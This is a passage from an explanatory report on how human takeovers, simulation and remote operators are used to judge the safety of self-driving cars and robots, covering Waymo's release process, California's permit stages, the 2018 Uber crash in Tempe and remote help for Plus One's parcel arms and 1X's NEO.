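| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the stopped Waymo car | 1 | 2 |
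| Another vehicle reverses into the Waymo car | 1 | 1 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Rear-end collision | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Head-on collision | 0 | 1 |

The table shows which collisions a test driver can prevent. A person at the wheel can do little about a car approaching from behind, so nearly all the rear-end collisions were real. Test drivers usually took over in time when vehicles crossed or turned, so nearly all of those collisions appear only in simulation. Counting only the real collisions would make being hit from behind look like the software's main problem.

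Of the 47 contacts, 17 carried at least a 10% chance of a minor or worse injury, and 13 of those were simulated. In the most severe contact, another car turned left across the Waymo car's path. The simulated Waymo car braked fully but had slowed by only 12 mph when they collided.

Even these 17 contacts are too few to calibrate an alarm to a 5% miss rate, because the ranking method of Luo and colleagues needs at least 19 failures for that. With 17, the lowest limit the method can set on the miss rate is 1 in 18, or 5.6%. With only the four real contacts, it would be 20%. Simulation therefore lowers the limit considerably, provided the simulated failures resemble real ones.

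None of the contacts fell into the two highest injury classes. But by the Darmstadt calculation, zero such contacts in 6.1 million miles is still compatible with a true rate of one every 2 million miles. Schwall and colleagues say the mileage is too small to draw meaningful conclusions about severe crashes, and that Waymo uses other tests for those.

Nearly all the contacts involved an error or traffic violation by someone else, including all eight in which an airbag inflated or would be expected to inflate. The Waymo cars never left the road or hit a fixed object, even in simulation. Those two types of crash, together with rollovers, account for 27% of fatal crashes on comparable American roads.

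These results are encouraging, but a car with the right of way may still be able to avoid a crash. In all three contacts with pedestrians or cyclists, the Waymo car had slowed and stopped just beforehand, perhaps in a way the other person didn't expect. Schwall and colleagues also warn against comparing the total with police-reported crashes. According to a US government estimate from 2010, 60% of property-damage crashes go unreported, and that figure excludes contacts without damage.

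The only driverless collision happened in September 2020, when another car hit the Waymo car from behind. Based on the test-driver data, we would expect about 0.5 contacts over 65,000 miles, with a 39% chance of at least one. One collision is consistent with that estimate, but a much safer or more dangerous car could easily have had one collision too.

### How much depends on the modelled driver

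The published counts use models that always give the same response to the same event. In the crosswalk example, suppose the modelled driver responds in one second, but one real driver in 20 takes longer than 1.7 seconds. Over 1,000 such takeovers, the model would predict no collisions, while real drivers would have about 50.

Under a model that assigns probabilities to different responses, each such takeover would count as 0.05 of a collision. Schwall and colleagues chose the single-response model for transparency and simplicity. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that the company uses both kinds of model.

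Assumptions about other drivers can also make the count too high. In the simulated head-on collision, a car was driving the wrong way late at night. The simulated Waymo car braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not react. This seems reasonable for someone on the wrong side of the road, but there would be no collision if that driver swerved in time.

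The takeovers that Waymo classed as harmless are a larger source of uncertainty. If the simulated car's path does not overlap anyone's recorded path, Waymo does not model how other people would have reacted, so the count can miss a collision with someone like the waiting pedestrian in the Darmstadt example. There were more than 29,000 disengagements. If Waymo missed a collision in one of every thousand, including them would add at least 29 contacts and double the simulated total.

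Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that collisions might have occurred in some events where the simulation showed none, for example because another driver was distracted. Readers can examine diagrams of 11 events, including all the most severe ones. However, outside researchers cannot rerun the analysis with different assumptions because Waymo's models are proprietary.

### When a simulation calls a takeover unnecessary

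Engineers can use the same technique to check the test driver's judgement. *VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test platform at Tongji University in Shanghai that combines real cars with simulated traffic. When the test driver takes over, the platform sends the scene to a traffic simulator, where the driving software continues and the simulated traffic reacts to it.

In their example, a car was turning left at a T-junction as another approached from the opposite direction. The safety driver took over, slowed down and let the other car pass at 19 km/h. In the simulation, the software went first and braked less, and the oncoming car slowed to let it through. Cui and colleagues concluded that the software could have handled the turn and that the takeover was inappropriate.

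That conclusion depends on the oncoming driver giving way. In another test on the same platform, with different driving software, the oncoming car sped up from 9 to 12 km/h to go through the junction first, and the turning car did not yield as expected. If the oncoming driver at the T-junction had also sped up, the takeover might have prevented a crash.

Cui and colleagues checked the platform's results against real driving in five kinds of traffic situation. For left turns, the correlation between real and simulated movements was 0.989. But a high correlation across whole manoeuvres does not establish whether a particular driver would have yielded, which is needed to judge the takeover.

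They also cite statistics showing that drivers initiate 77% of takeovers themselves, without a system failure. Some of these takeovers are probably unnecessary, but in others the driver may have noticed a danger that the software missed. Before removing a takeover from a safety critic's failure data, engineers should simulate a range of reactions from the other driver. If even a few plausible reactions end in a crash, the takeover should stay in the data.

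### What a release has to pass

Waymo also uses simulated takeovers when deciding whether to remove the test driver. In 2020, it introduced its cars to a new place in three steps. First people drove the cars, then the software drove with a test driver on board, and finally the cars drove without anyone at the wheel. Remote staff could answer queries from the car's software or tell the car to pull over, but could not steer it.

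Before the last step, Waymo estimated how often the software would crash, fail to complete a trip or break traffic rules in that area. Part of the evidence came from test-driver miles with simulated takeovers. The rest came from running new software on recordings of earlier drives, simulating the Waymo car and, where necessary, the other road users.

The second method resembles shadow mode, because the new software receives recorded inputs and cannot move a real car. Engineers can test far more miles this way, and Waymo reported simulating millions every day. But the simulated car diverges from the real one, as at Darmstadt, so the result depends more on the models of other road users. Waymo considers the test-driver method more credible because the software controlled a real car for nearly the whole drive. Waymo also braked real cars on a test track to check that the simulated ones slowed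 in the same way.

Waymo compared the predicted crash rates with estimates for human drivers under similar conditions, giving the most weight to serious injuries. It also tested the software in thousands of simulated emergencies and compared its responses with those of a model driver. A Safety Board of senior executives coordinated the safety decisions. Waymo then began driverless service on a small scale and expanded it if the cars performed as predicted.

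*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria Waymo uses to approve a release. They cover cybersecurity, the safety of individual components, traffic rules, encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, and monitoring of cars already in service. Waymo applies the same analysis to major software updates, new areas and new vehicles, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

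As one criterion for letting a car drive without a person, Waymo combines real collisions, simulated collisions and near-collisions into a predicted rate per million miles for each level of severity. It compares these rates with adjusted human rates and with those of earlier software versions. The simulated outcomes of takeovers count directly towards the decision.

In emergencies caused by others, the software is judged against a model driver who is sober and already watching the danger. This standard is demanding because real drivers are sometimes drunk or looking elsewhere. Another criterion limits how often cars stop unnecessarily, drive slowly or need someone to retrieve them. Without it, the software could reduce its predicted crash rate by keeping the car still whenever it was uncertain.

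The people responsible for each method propose targets before a review begins. A committee of senior managers examines the proposals and later drafts a recommendation on the release. The Safety Board makes the final decision on both the targets and the release. Setting targets in advance makes it harder to lower the standard after seeing the results. But Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are or by what margin a release met them.

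Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo also cannot yet combine the twelve results into a single number, because the risks are so different, so the board has to use judgement. No criterion automatically overrides the others, but Waymo has occasionally blocked a release or restricted cars already in service because of a single event.

The board also decides how to deploy an approved release. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software to part of the fleet first, and limit the total mileage in each city. The mileage limit serves the same purpose as Wachenfeld's rule at Darmstadt, though Wachenfeld gives a formula.

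Once the cars are in service, Waymo compares its predictions with the cars' crash record. It doesn't have to simulate how those crashes would have ended, because no test driver took over. A gradual rollout matters because passengers and other road users are exposed to the risk before Waymo can make this comparison. If monitoring reveals a new danger, Waymo can suspend all or part of the service.

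### California's permit stages

Waymo also needs permission from the state. The California DMV announced new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), some of which took effect immediately and others later. Manufacturers have to pass through three stages in order.

| Stage | Person in the driver's seat | Requirement for light vehicles before the next stage |
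|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A test driver ready to take over | 50,000 miles and a safety case |
| Driverless testing | None required | A further 50,000 miles and a safety case |
| Deployment | None required | No further stage; the DMV can restrict or revoke the permit |

Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles at each testing stage, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Heavy vehicles need 500,000. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that heavy vehicles must complete at least 200,000 of their million total miles in California.

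The public may ride in test cars only if the manufacturer receives no payment. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as operation on public roads outside an authorised testing programme.

Silent miles probably do not count towards any of these totals. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a car is in autonomous mode when the automated system performs the driving task, and in conventional mode when a person drives with the system disengaged. Software in shadow mode does none of the driving, so even Tesla's billions of silent miles would probably not help the company meet the first requirement.

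The second requirement is clearer. Sidley describes it as 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads under a driverless testing permit, so silent and simulated miles don't count.

Silent tests could still support the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. A manufacturer may describe how its tests cover both known dangers and those nobody has yet identified. The Darmstadt researchers designed their silent tests to find the unidentified ones. The DMV reviews the safety case and may consult outside experts.

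The safety case matters because the required mileage is weak evidence on its own. At the combined rate of real and simulated contacts in Waymo's 2019 test-driver data, a car would have a 69% chance of completing 50,000 driverless miles without a contact. A car with three times that contact rate would still have a 32% chance. The first 50,000 miles are even weaker evidence about crashes, because a good test driver prevents many of them.

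The decision therefore depends largely on what counts as an unreasonable risk. Covington notes that the regulations do not define the term. Waymo uses the same phrase for its own standard and does not publish its targets. A manufacturer and the DMV could agree on the predicted crash rate and still disagree about whether the car was ready.

A permit also covers only specified operations, and certain changes require a new approval. A Waymo filing with the California Public Utilities Commission includes a map of where its cars may operate and the DMV's approval, dated 21 November 2025, of an amended deployment permit. Under the 2026 rules, manufacturers must also report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. The DMV can respond to safety problems without banning a fleet, by limiting its size or the places, speeds and weather in which it operates.

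## The Uber test-car crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was under human-gated control rather than in shadow mode, so the software drove and an operator, the only person in the car, was supposed to take over in an emergency. The operator had been looking down towards her phone.

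The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It had been driving itself for 19 minutes on a road with a 45 mph limit.

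| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Not yet detected | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
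| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer around; the software suppresses braking |
| About 1 | – | Bicycle | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
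| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator takes the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the emergency only because the software was preparing for a right turn.

Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lanes. Uber had not programmed it to consider crossing the road a likely goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Yet the company trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

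Some early figures differed slightly from the final ones. Fortune (2018), reporting on the preliminary investigation, said the software recognised the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact and quoted the NTSB as writing that the system was "not designed to alert the operator". The final investigation established that an alarm did sound, but only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the operator to respond usefully.

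### Braking less to avoid false alarms

Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate of change in deceleration) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but no alarm sounded when the delay began.

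If the danger remained after one second, the software braked up to its limits only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. It chose to make unnecessary braking rare and rely on the operator to handle real dangers that the software left unresolved.

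The one-second delay was only part of the problem. Under Uber's jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², but the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 22 m from the point of impact. Braking immediately within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph, or to about 23 mph with the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted. Most of the lost time came earlier, when the software was tracking Herzberg but predicting the wrong path for her.

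The risk from such a design can change with the operator's attention, even if the software doesn't change. In an invented example, the software leaves 30% of emergencies to an operator who catches 95% of them, so 1.5% of all emergencies end in a crash. If she spends a third of the time looking at her phone and misses every emergency that starts while she is looking at it, the figure rises to 11%.

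Uber also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its software was driving. According to Fortune, the company's aim was to reduce "the potential for erratic behavior". In the final investigation, Uber and Volvo said more specifically that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brake module had no way to resolve conflicting commands.

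Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before, slowing the car enough in most cases for her to get past. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the simulation may be too favourable. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a track with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle.

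### The operator and her employer

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch where the crash later happened. She said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the collision.

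The investigators also blamed Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, which is inadequate monitoring of a machine that usually works. Other contributing factors included Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rules, then dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

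Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no one alongside to notice missed hazards or phone use. Fortune (2019) reported that GM's self-driving company Cruise used two operators per car.

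Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager solely responsible for assessing the risks of road testing. That duty fell to the head of operations, who had no background in safety management. These gaps make the NTSB's criticism of the braking design more persuasive. Uber suppressed doubtful alarms, which can be reasonable in an experimental system, but it had also disabled the Volvo's automatic braking and removed the second operator, and it did little to check that the one remaining safeguard, the operator behind the wheel, worked.

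### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. A habit formed over many uneventful drives is a plausible explanation for her streaming. She started before the car reached a public road, too early for a gradual loss of attention during that drive to be the cause. In research cited by the NTSB, people were worse at detecting failures when a system failed less often, which supports Koopman and Osyk's warning.

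People can also miss a danger while looking straight at it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In the part most relevant to Tempe, 76 people supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. The car ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag.

Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit the object while looking at it, despite explicit instructions about the system's limits. All the drivers who crashed had high trust in the automation, and having to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference. Some may have thought a garbage bag wasn't worth avoiding, so the figure may overstate how many would hit a person. Still, a camera that only checks where people are looking would have rated the drivers who crashed as attentive.

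In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) compared supervising automation with driving. They assigned 91 students to one of seven conditions in a desktop simulator. Some supervised automation, some drove with automation that took over when they were distracted, and some drove without help. Everyone also had to remember numbers shown on a separate screen. Two obstacles appeared during the drive, and the automation in the supervised conditions ignored both.

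Supervisors looked away more and failed to respond to more hazards than people in the other two groups. Keeping a hand on the wheel helped in this experiment, unlike on the test track. The drives lasted less than three minutes and the number task was deliberately distracting, so the experiment is weak evidence about long shifts. But it suggests that supervising can be harder than driving even before fatigue sets in.

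Attention can also fade on longer drives. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews evidence that drivers with very little to do can become less vigilant and respond worse to danger. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites an experiment in which people detected 15% fewer targets after 30 minutes of a monotonous task. That result doesn't translate directly into a crash rate, but it suggests that attention can fall well before the end of an ordinary shift.

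### Cameras, breaks and a second operator

Supervision can work. Waymo's test drivers, for example, usually took over in time when other vehicles crossed their path. A company can also make supervision easier, and Uber made several changes before it resumed testing in December 2018.

After the crash, Uber again put two people in each car. A camera now sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in that seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. The limit had been ten hours of driving, with a break after at most four and a half.

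The camera most directly addresses what went wrong in Tempe. The operator's last downward glance began about six seconds before impact. A chime after three seconds would have left her about three seconds to look up and brake, which might have been enough. A chime after five seconds would not have made her look up any sooner than she did. But her 26.5-second glance on the first loop would have triggered a report more than 20 minutes before the crash, giving a supervisor the chance to call her back.

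*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) presents a monitor that combines data from the driver and the car, but it doesn't account for fatigue or drowsiness. Shorter shifts should reduce fatigue, but they would not have helped in Tempe. The NTSB ruled out fatigue there, and the operator had been driving or supervising for only about 45 minutes that evening.

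A second operator adds another chance to spot a danger and makes it harder for either person to watch television unnoticed. If each person independently missed 28% of dangers, both would miss the same danger only 8% of the time. But two people who have sat through the same uneventful drives probably expect the same things, so the real figure would be higher. Uber's second operator also recorded events and couldn't always watch the road. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the camera only began to address the weaknesses in oversight.

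Uber reduced its dependence on operators too. It kept Volvo's warning and braking systems active, stopped discarding an object's past positions and programmed the software to expect jaywalkers. It shortened the suppression period in steps before removing it, and let the software brake hard even when that could only make a crash less severe. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result doesn't establish how often false braking would have occurred at 45 mph.

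In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. This is evidence that Uber had fixed the faults it knew had contributed to her death, but weaker evidence that the software was ready for other faults. Uber also created a separate safety department and began work on a formal safety management system, which it expected to take four or five years.

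### When the human is already driving

In pure shadow mode, the operator would have done the steering and braking herself. She could still have looked at her phone, but she would have had no automation to rely on.

Running the software silently while a human drove could have revealed some of its faults. When a jaywalker crossed in front of the car, engineers could have compared the software's changing classifications with the jaywalker's actual path. They could also have counted how often the software would have braked hard unnecessarily at 45 mph, a count Tesla said it would make for its own emergency braking. That would have helped Uber decide whether it needed action suppression.

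Shadow-mode runs can't measure how reliably an operator will catch the software's mistakes after she stops driving. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, but trainees expect something to happen. Before engineers set a braking threshold that relies on the operator, a better test would be to stage a failure after at least half an hour of uneventful automation, as the test-track researchers did.

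## Warehouse and household robots with remote operators

The operator in Tempe had to watch the road for the whole trip because a car at 45 mph, unlike a robot arm beside a conveyor belt, can't pause while someone works out what is ahead. Plus One Robotics sells parcel-picking arms that stop and call a remote employee when the software's confidence is low. 1X also offers help from remote employees with NEO, its humanoid robot for the home. Stopping is less of a safeguard for NEO, which has to keep its balance and may have a child at its feet.

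### Parcel arms that call for help

While the arm puts down one parcel, a camera photographs the others and the software chooses the next. Control is robot-gated, so if the software's confidence is below a threshold, the arm waits for a remote employee, called a crew chief, to choose the parcel, as Robotics 24/7 described in April 2024. Each request comes with a screen capture, according to Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, an employee's account. The crew chief can answer with a click, for instance on "Empty" if there is nothing left to pick.

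Plus One Robotics' *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* reports that remote operators stepped in on 3.8 million of the 250 million picks made by 60 robots in 2023, or about one in 66. They responded within two to five seconds, and more than 98% of problems didn't need anyone on site. If that percentage applies to the 3.8 million picks, fewer than one pick in 3,300 needed someone on site. An arm making 25 picks a minute would then need a remote operator about every two and a half minutes and a visit less than once every two hours.

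In May 2026, Plus One streamed eight hours of parcel picking live. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported 19,784 picks but no count of human interventions. At the 2023 rate, there would have been about 300 interventions.

The crew chief writes that she can control "20 or more robots" at once. With 20 arms at the 2023 rate, she would get 7.6 calls a minute. Robotics 24/7 reports about six seconds per call, so she would be busy for 46 seconds of every minute. These figures come from different years and sites, but they suggest that boredom, a likely problem in Tempe, is not the main risk here. If a batch of odd parcels doubled the calls, some arms would have to wait for her.

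The call rate doesn't measure how often the software was confident but wrong. Plus One can detect some of those errors because a second camera checks where each parcel lands and whether the arm has picked up two at once. Engineers could also easily count unnecessary calls by recording the software's first choice before each call and comparing it with the crew chief's answer. This would be a shadow test of a single decision, but Plus One doesn't say whether it does this.

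Plus One does publish enough to show how costs could determine a threshold. It puts the cost of 300,000 on-site interventions at $15 million and the same number of remote ones at $750,000, or $50 and $2.50 each. If the only cost of a bad pick is the visit, calling a remote operator is worthwhile when the chance of otherwise needing a visit exceeds 5%. But the company also says that remote help on the 3.8 million picks saved nearly $5 million, or about $1.30 per pick, so most of those calls can't have saved a $50 visit.

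### Remote help as a stage or a permanent service

In the staged autonomy described in earlier sections, human help is meant to be phased out. Plus One Robotics' *Robots work. People rule* likewise describes crew chiefs as "training wheels for the AI while it's learning". The company's chief executive, Erik Nieves, is more sceptical about removing them. He told Robotics 24/7 that a warehouse whose software had learned every product could run without people for "about two days", until some item arrived in new packaging.

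Nieves expects each crew chief to oversee more robots as the software learns from the chiefs' corrections. Fewer calls for help would be weak evidence of learning, though, because changing the threshold for calling can also reduce them. To distinguish the two causes, a customer would need the number of misplaced parcels as well as the number of calls.

### A home robot with an operator by appointment

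*NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced the NEO robot in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month. NEO is supposed to do basic tasks by itself, such as opening the door to guests and fetching things. If it hasn't learned a chore, the owner can schedule a session with a "1X Expert", who guides the robot through it.

According to SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the expert is a 1X employee in the United States who wears a virtual-reality headset and controls NEO's movements. The owner books the session, then lets the expert in by voice or phone. Owners can also steer the robot themselves with a headset. 1X blocks cooking entirely at first.

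The owner therefore decides when to bring in a person, usually before the chore begins. This works when NEO obviously can't do the chore, but not when it seems able to and then makes a mistake, such as dropping a glass. The published descriptions of the service don't mention a risk score that would make NEO stop partway through a chore and call an expert.

It is also unclear how much NEO will do alone. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that it completed no task without a human operator when The Wall Street Journal tested it for a day in October 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that people would do most of the work remotely at first. SlashGear reports that he expected NEO to handle most tasks autonomously later in 2026, though not very well at first. 1X (2026) announced on 30 April that its California factory was in full production.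 The robots were going to its laboratory and internal home tests, and the company planned the first customer deliveries for later in the year. According to OODA Loop, 1X had not specified which functions would work autonomously at launch.

An expert session would suit shadow mode in the strict sense, because a person controls the robot throughout. After 50 sessions of unloading a dishwasher, engineers could see where the policy disagreed with the experts and how often a safety critic would have stopped the policy. They still wouldn't know whether the policy would have broken a plate. 1X says that NEO learns from the sessions but doesn't say whether a policy runs silently during them.

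| Question | Plus One's parcel arms | 1X's NEO |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts by default? | The software | The software for basic tasks |
| What brings in a person? | Confidence below a threshold | A session booked by the owner |
| How many robots does one person oversee? | 20 or more, by one employee's account | Not stated |
| What does the company record? | Difficult picks, with the crew chief's answers and tags | Data from the home, unless the owner opts out |
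| Does a policy run silently while a person helps? | Not stated | Not stated |
| What are the safety threshold and its miss rate? | Not stated | Not stated |
| What must the software pass to get more authority? | Not stated | Not stated |

"Not stated" in the table means the company's descriptions of its remote service don't give an answer. The lack of a stated test for giving the software more authority matters most for NEO, because steering a humanoid takes a person's full attention. If 10,000 robots, about a year's production, each needed one hour of help a day, 1X would need 1,250 experts working eight-hour shifts with no gaps between sessions. That would give the company a strong financial reason to hand chores to the software early.

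### Asking a person or relying on a guardrail

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* divides safeguards for a working robot into those that hand control to a person and those that detect or prevent hazards automatically, which it calls guardrails. It warns that monitoring a robot's uncertainty probably won't catch every dangerous situation. For example, a policy might confidently tidy away a blanket by leaving it on a space heater.

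A guardrail can act even when the policy is confident, but it has to detect the hazard. The paper argues that a robot with many skills may need a guardrail with an equally broad understanding of safety. It still favours more research on guardrails that prevent failures. It is a research agenda and doesn't test the two approaches against each other.

Many household accidents happen too quickly for the robot to ask a person for help. A cup knocked off a 90 cm worktop hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, while Plus One's crew chiefs take at least two seconds to respond. Only an automatic system, or a more careful movement beforehand, could prevent this. A person is more useful when the robot can safely wait, for instance if it can't tell which of two bottles contains bleach.

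The blanket over the heater is difficult for a different reason, which is that the fire starts long after the robot acts. Suppose the blanket catches fire after 20 minutes and the robot executes 20 actions a second, so the fire is 24,000 steps away. Even with a discount of 0.999 per step, the kind of safety critic described earlier would give a fire that was certain to happen a score below one in ten billion. A rule against covering heaters would work better, but only if someone thought to write it beforehand.

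Household failures also vary far more in severity than warehouse ones. The 5% threshold calculated from Plus One's costs might be acceptable for dropping socks, but not for falling on a toddler. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* therefore calls for separate measures by severity. It also recommends soft materials, which reduce the harm when software fails. NEO's soft body and 30 kg weight should help in a gentle bump, but the robot could still injure a small child if it fell on one.

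### Why a threshold may not transfer to another home

All of Plus One's robots share one AI model. In Mouser Electronics' *Meeting an Innovator in Industry 5.0*, Nieves argues that this makes sense because the same parcel may pass through several companies' sites. Plus One can give customers who don't want to pool their data a separate model, which has to learn from scratch. Engineers would have to check that model's confidence threshold separately, because the same score may mean something different in another model.

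A warehouse can produce the data for that check quickly. An arm making 1,500 picks an hour with a 0.1% failure rate, an invented figure, would reach the 19 failures needed for a 5% miss rate in about 13 hours. A home robot that did 20 tasks a day and failed at 1% of them would need 95 days. Most of those failures would be minor, so they would be of little use for setting the threshold needed to prevent an injury.

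1X could instead calibrate a threshold in test homes and apply it everywhere. Suppose the threshold misses 5% of dangerous actions across 100 homes, and each home has the same number of them. It might miss 1% in 90 homes and 41% in the other ten, perhaps because those have glass tables that the cameras see poorly. A low average miss rate therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in every home.

How reliably a threshold works in a new home depends more on the number of homes tested than on the total number of failures observed. Suppose engineers observe 19 homes for a month each and set the threshold at the lowest critic score that any failure received. If a twentieth home resembles the others, the chance that it has a failure scoring below the threshold in a month is at most 5%. With only five test homes, the upper limit is about 17%, even if those homes produced a thousand failures.

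*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* recommends more work on conformal prediction, but that method requires a new home to resemble the earlier ones, and it may not. A home can also change after the robot arrives. A baby who could only lie on a blanket at first may be crawling near the robot a few months later.

### Who sees into the home

SMARTmania reports that an expert sees the home through two wide-angle cameras at about an adult's eye height. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says the expert can also hear through the robot. The lights on NEO's ears change colour while someone is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the video and to let owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. SMARTmania points out that blurring people doesn't hide letters on a table, and that a robot kept out of the bathroom can't clean it.

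Blurring could also reduce safety. An expert who sees a child as a blurred shape may not notice the child reaching for the cup in NEO's hand. A safety critic would also have trouble learning such warning signs if 1X blurred its training recordings in the same way.

Owners can decline to share data for training. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X saying that it does not sell the data or use it to build profiles of owners, but Børnich has said that the company can't improve the product without owners' data. If families with young children opt out more often than others, 1X will have the least data from the homes where it most needs to test a threshold. The owner's permission also doesn't mean that a guest or a cleaner has agreed to appear on camera.

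The documents for early buyers contained little about any of this. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) require buyers to consent to the company's privacy policy and leave other conditions to terms of sale shown at purchase. The 27 October version of 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the website and doesn't mention the robot's cameras, microphones or remote sessions. Buyers could cancel for a full refund until 14 days after 1X invited them to complete the order, so they didn't have to accept the later terms unseen.

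A shadow test could need less access than an expert session. NEO could compare the policy's actions with the human operator's onboard and send 1X only the number of disagreements and alarms. Engineers would need video to see why a disagreement happened, but they could ask the owner for that clip alone. Security would still matter because a live session sends video out of the home. Børnich has acknowledged that a breach is always possible, according to The Jerusalem Post.

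### What the safety standards cover

NVIDIA, which sells computers for robots and helps write several safety standards, names IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 as foundations for robot safety. Both are functional safety standards, which cover the parts of a machine that must work to prevent harm, such as an emergency stop. They apply to those parts whether a person, a conventional program or a learned policy controls the robot.

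IEC 61508 grades safety functions by integrity level. At level 3, a function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. By the Darmstadt calculation, showing this through testing alone would take about 30 million hours without a failure. Ten thousand home robots working four hours a day would need about two years to log those hours. The standard instead relies on calculated failure rates for hardware and on strict procedures for designing and checking software. A learned policy is hard to check this way because no engineer wrote out the rules it follows.

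Developers can avoid much of the problem by keeping the policy out of the safety function. NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer has a separate safety processor with its own power supply and clock, so the processor should keep working if the AI software has a fault. It could run a program that limits the robot's speed near people whatever the policy outputs, much like the fixed shield in Zhong and colleagues' system. The program would not stop the robot from mixing bleach with ammonia unless someone had added a check for that.

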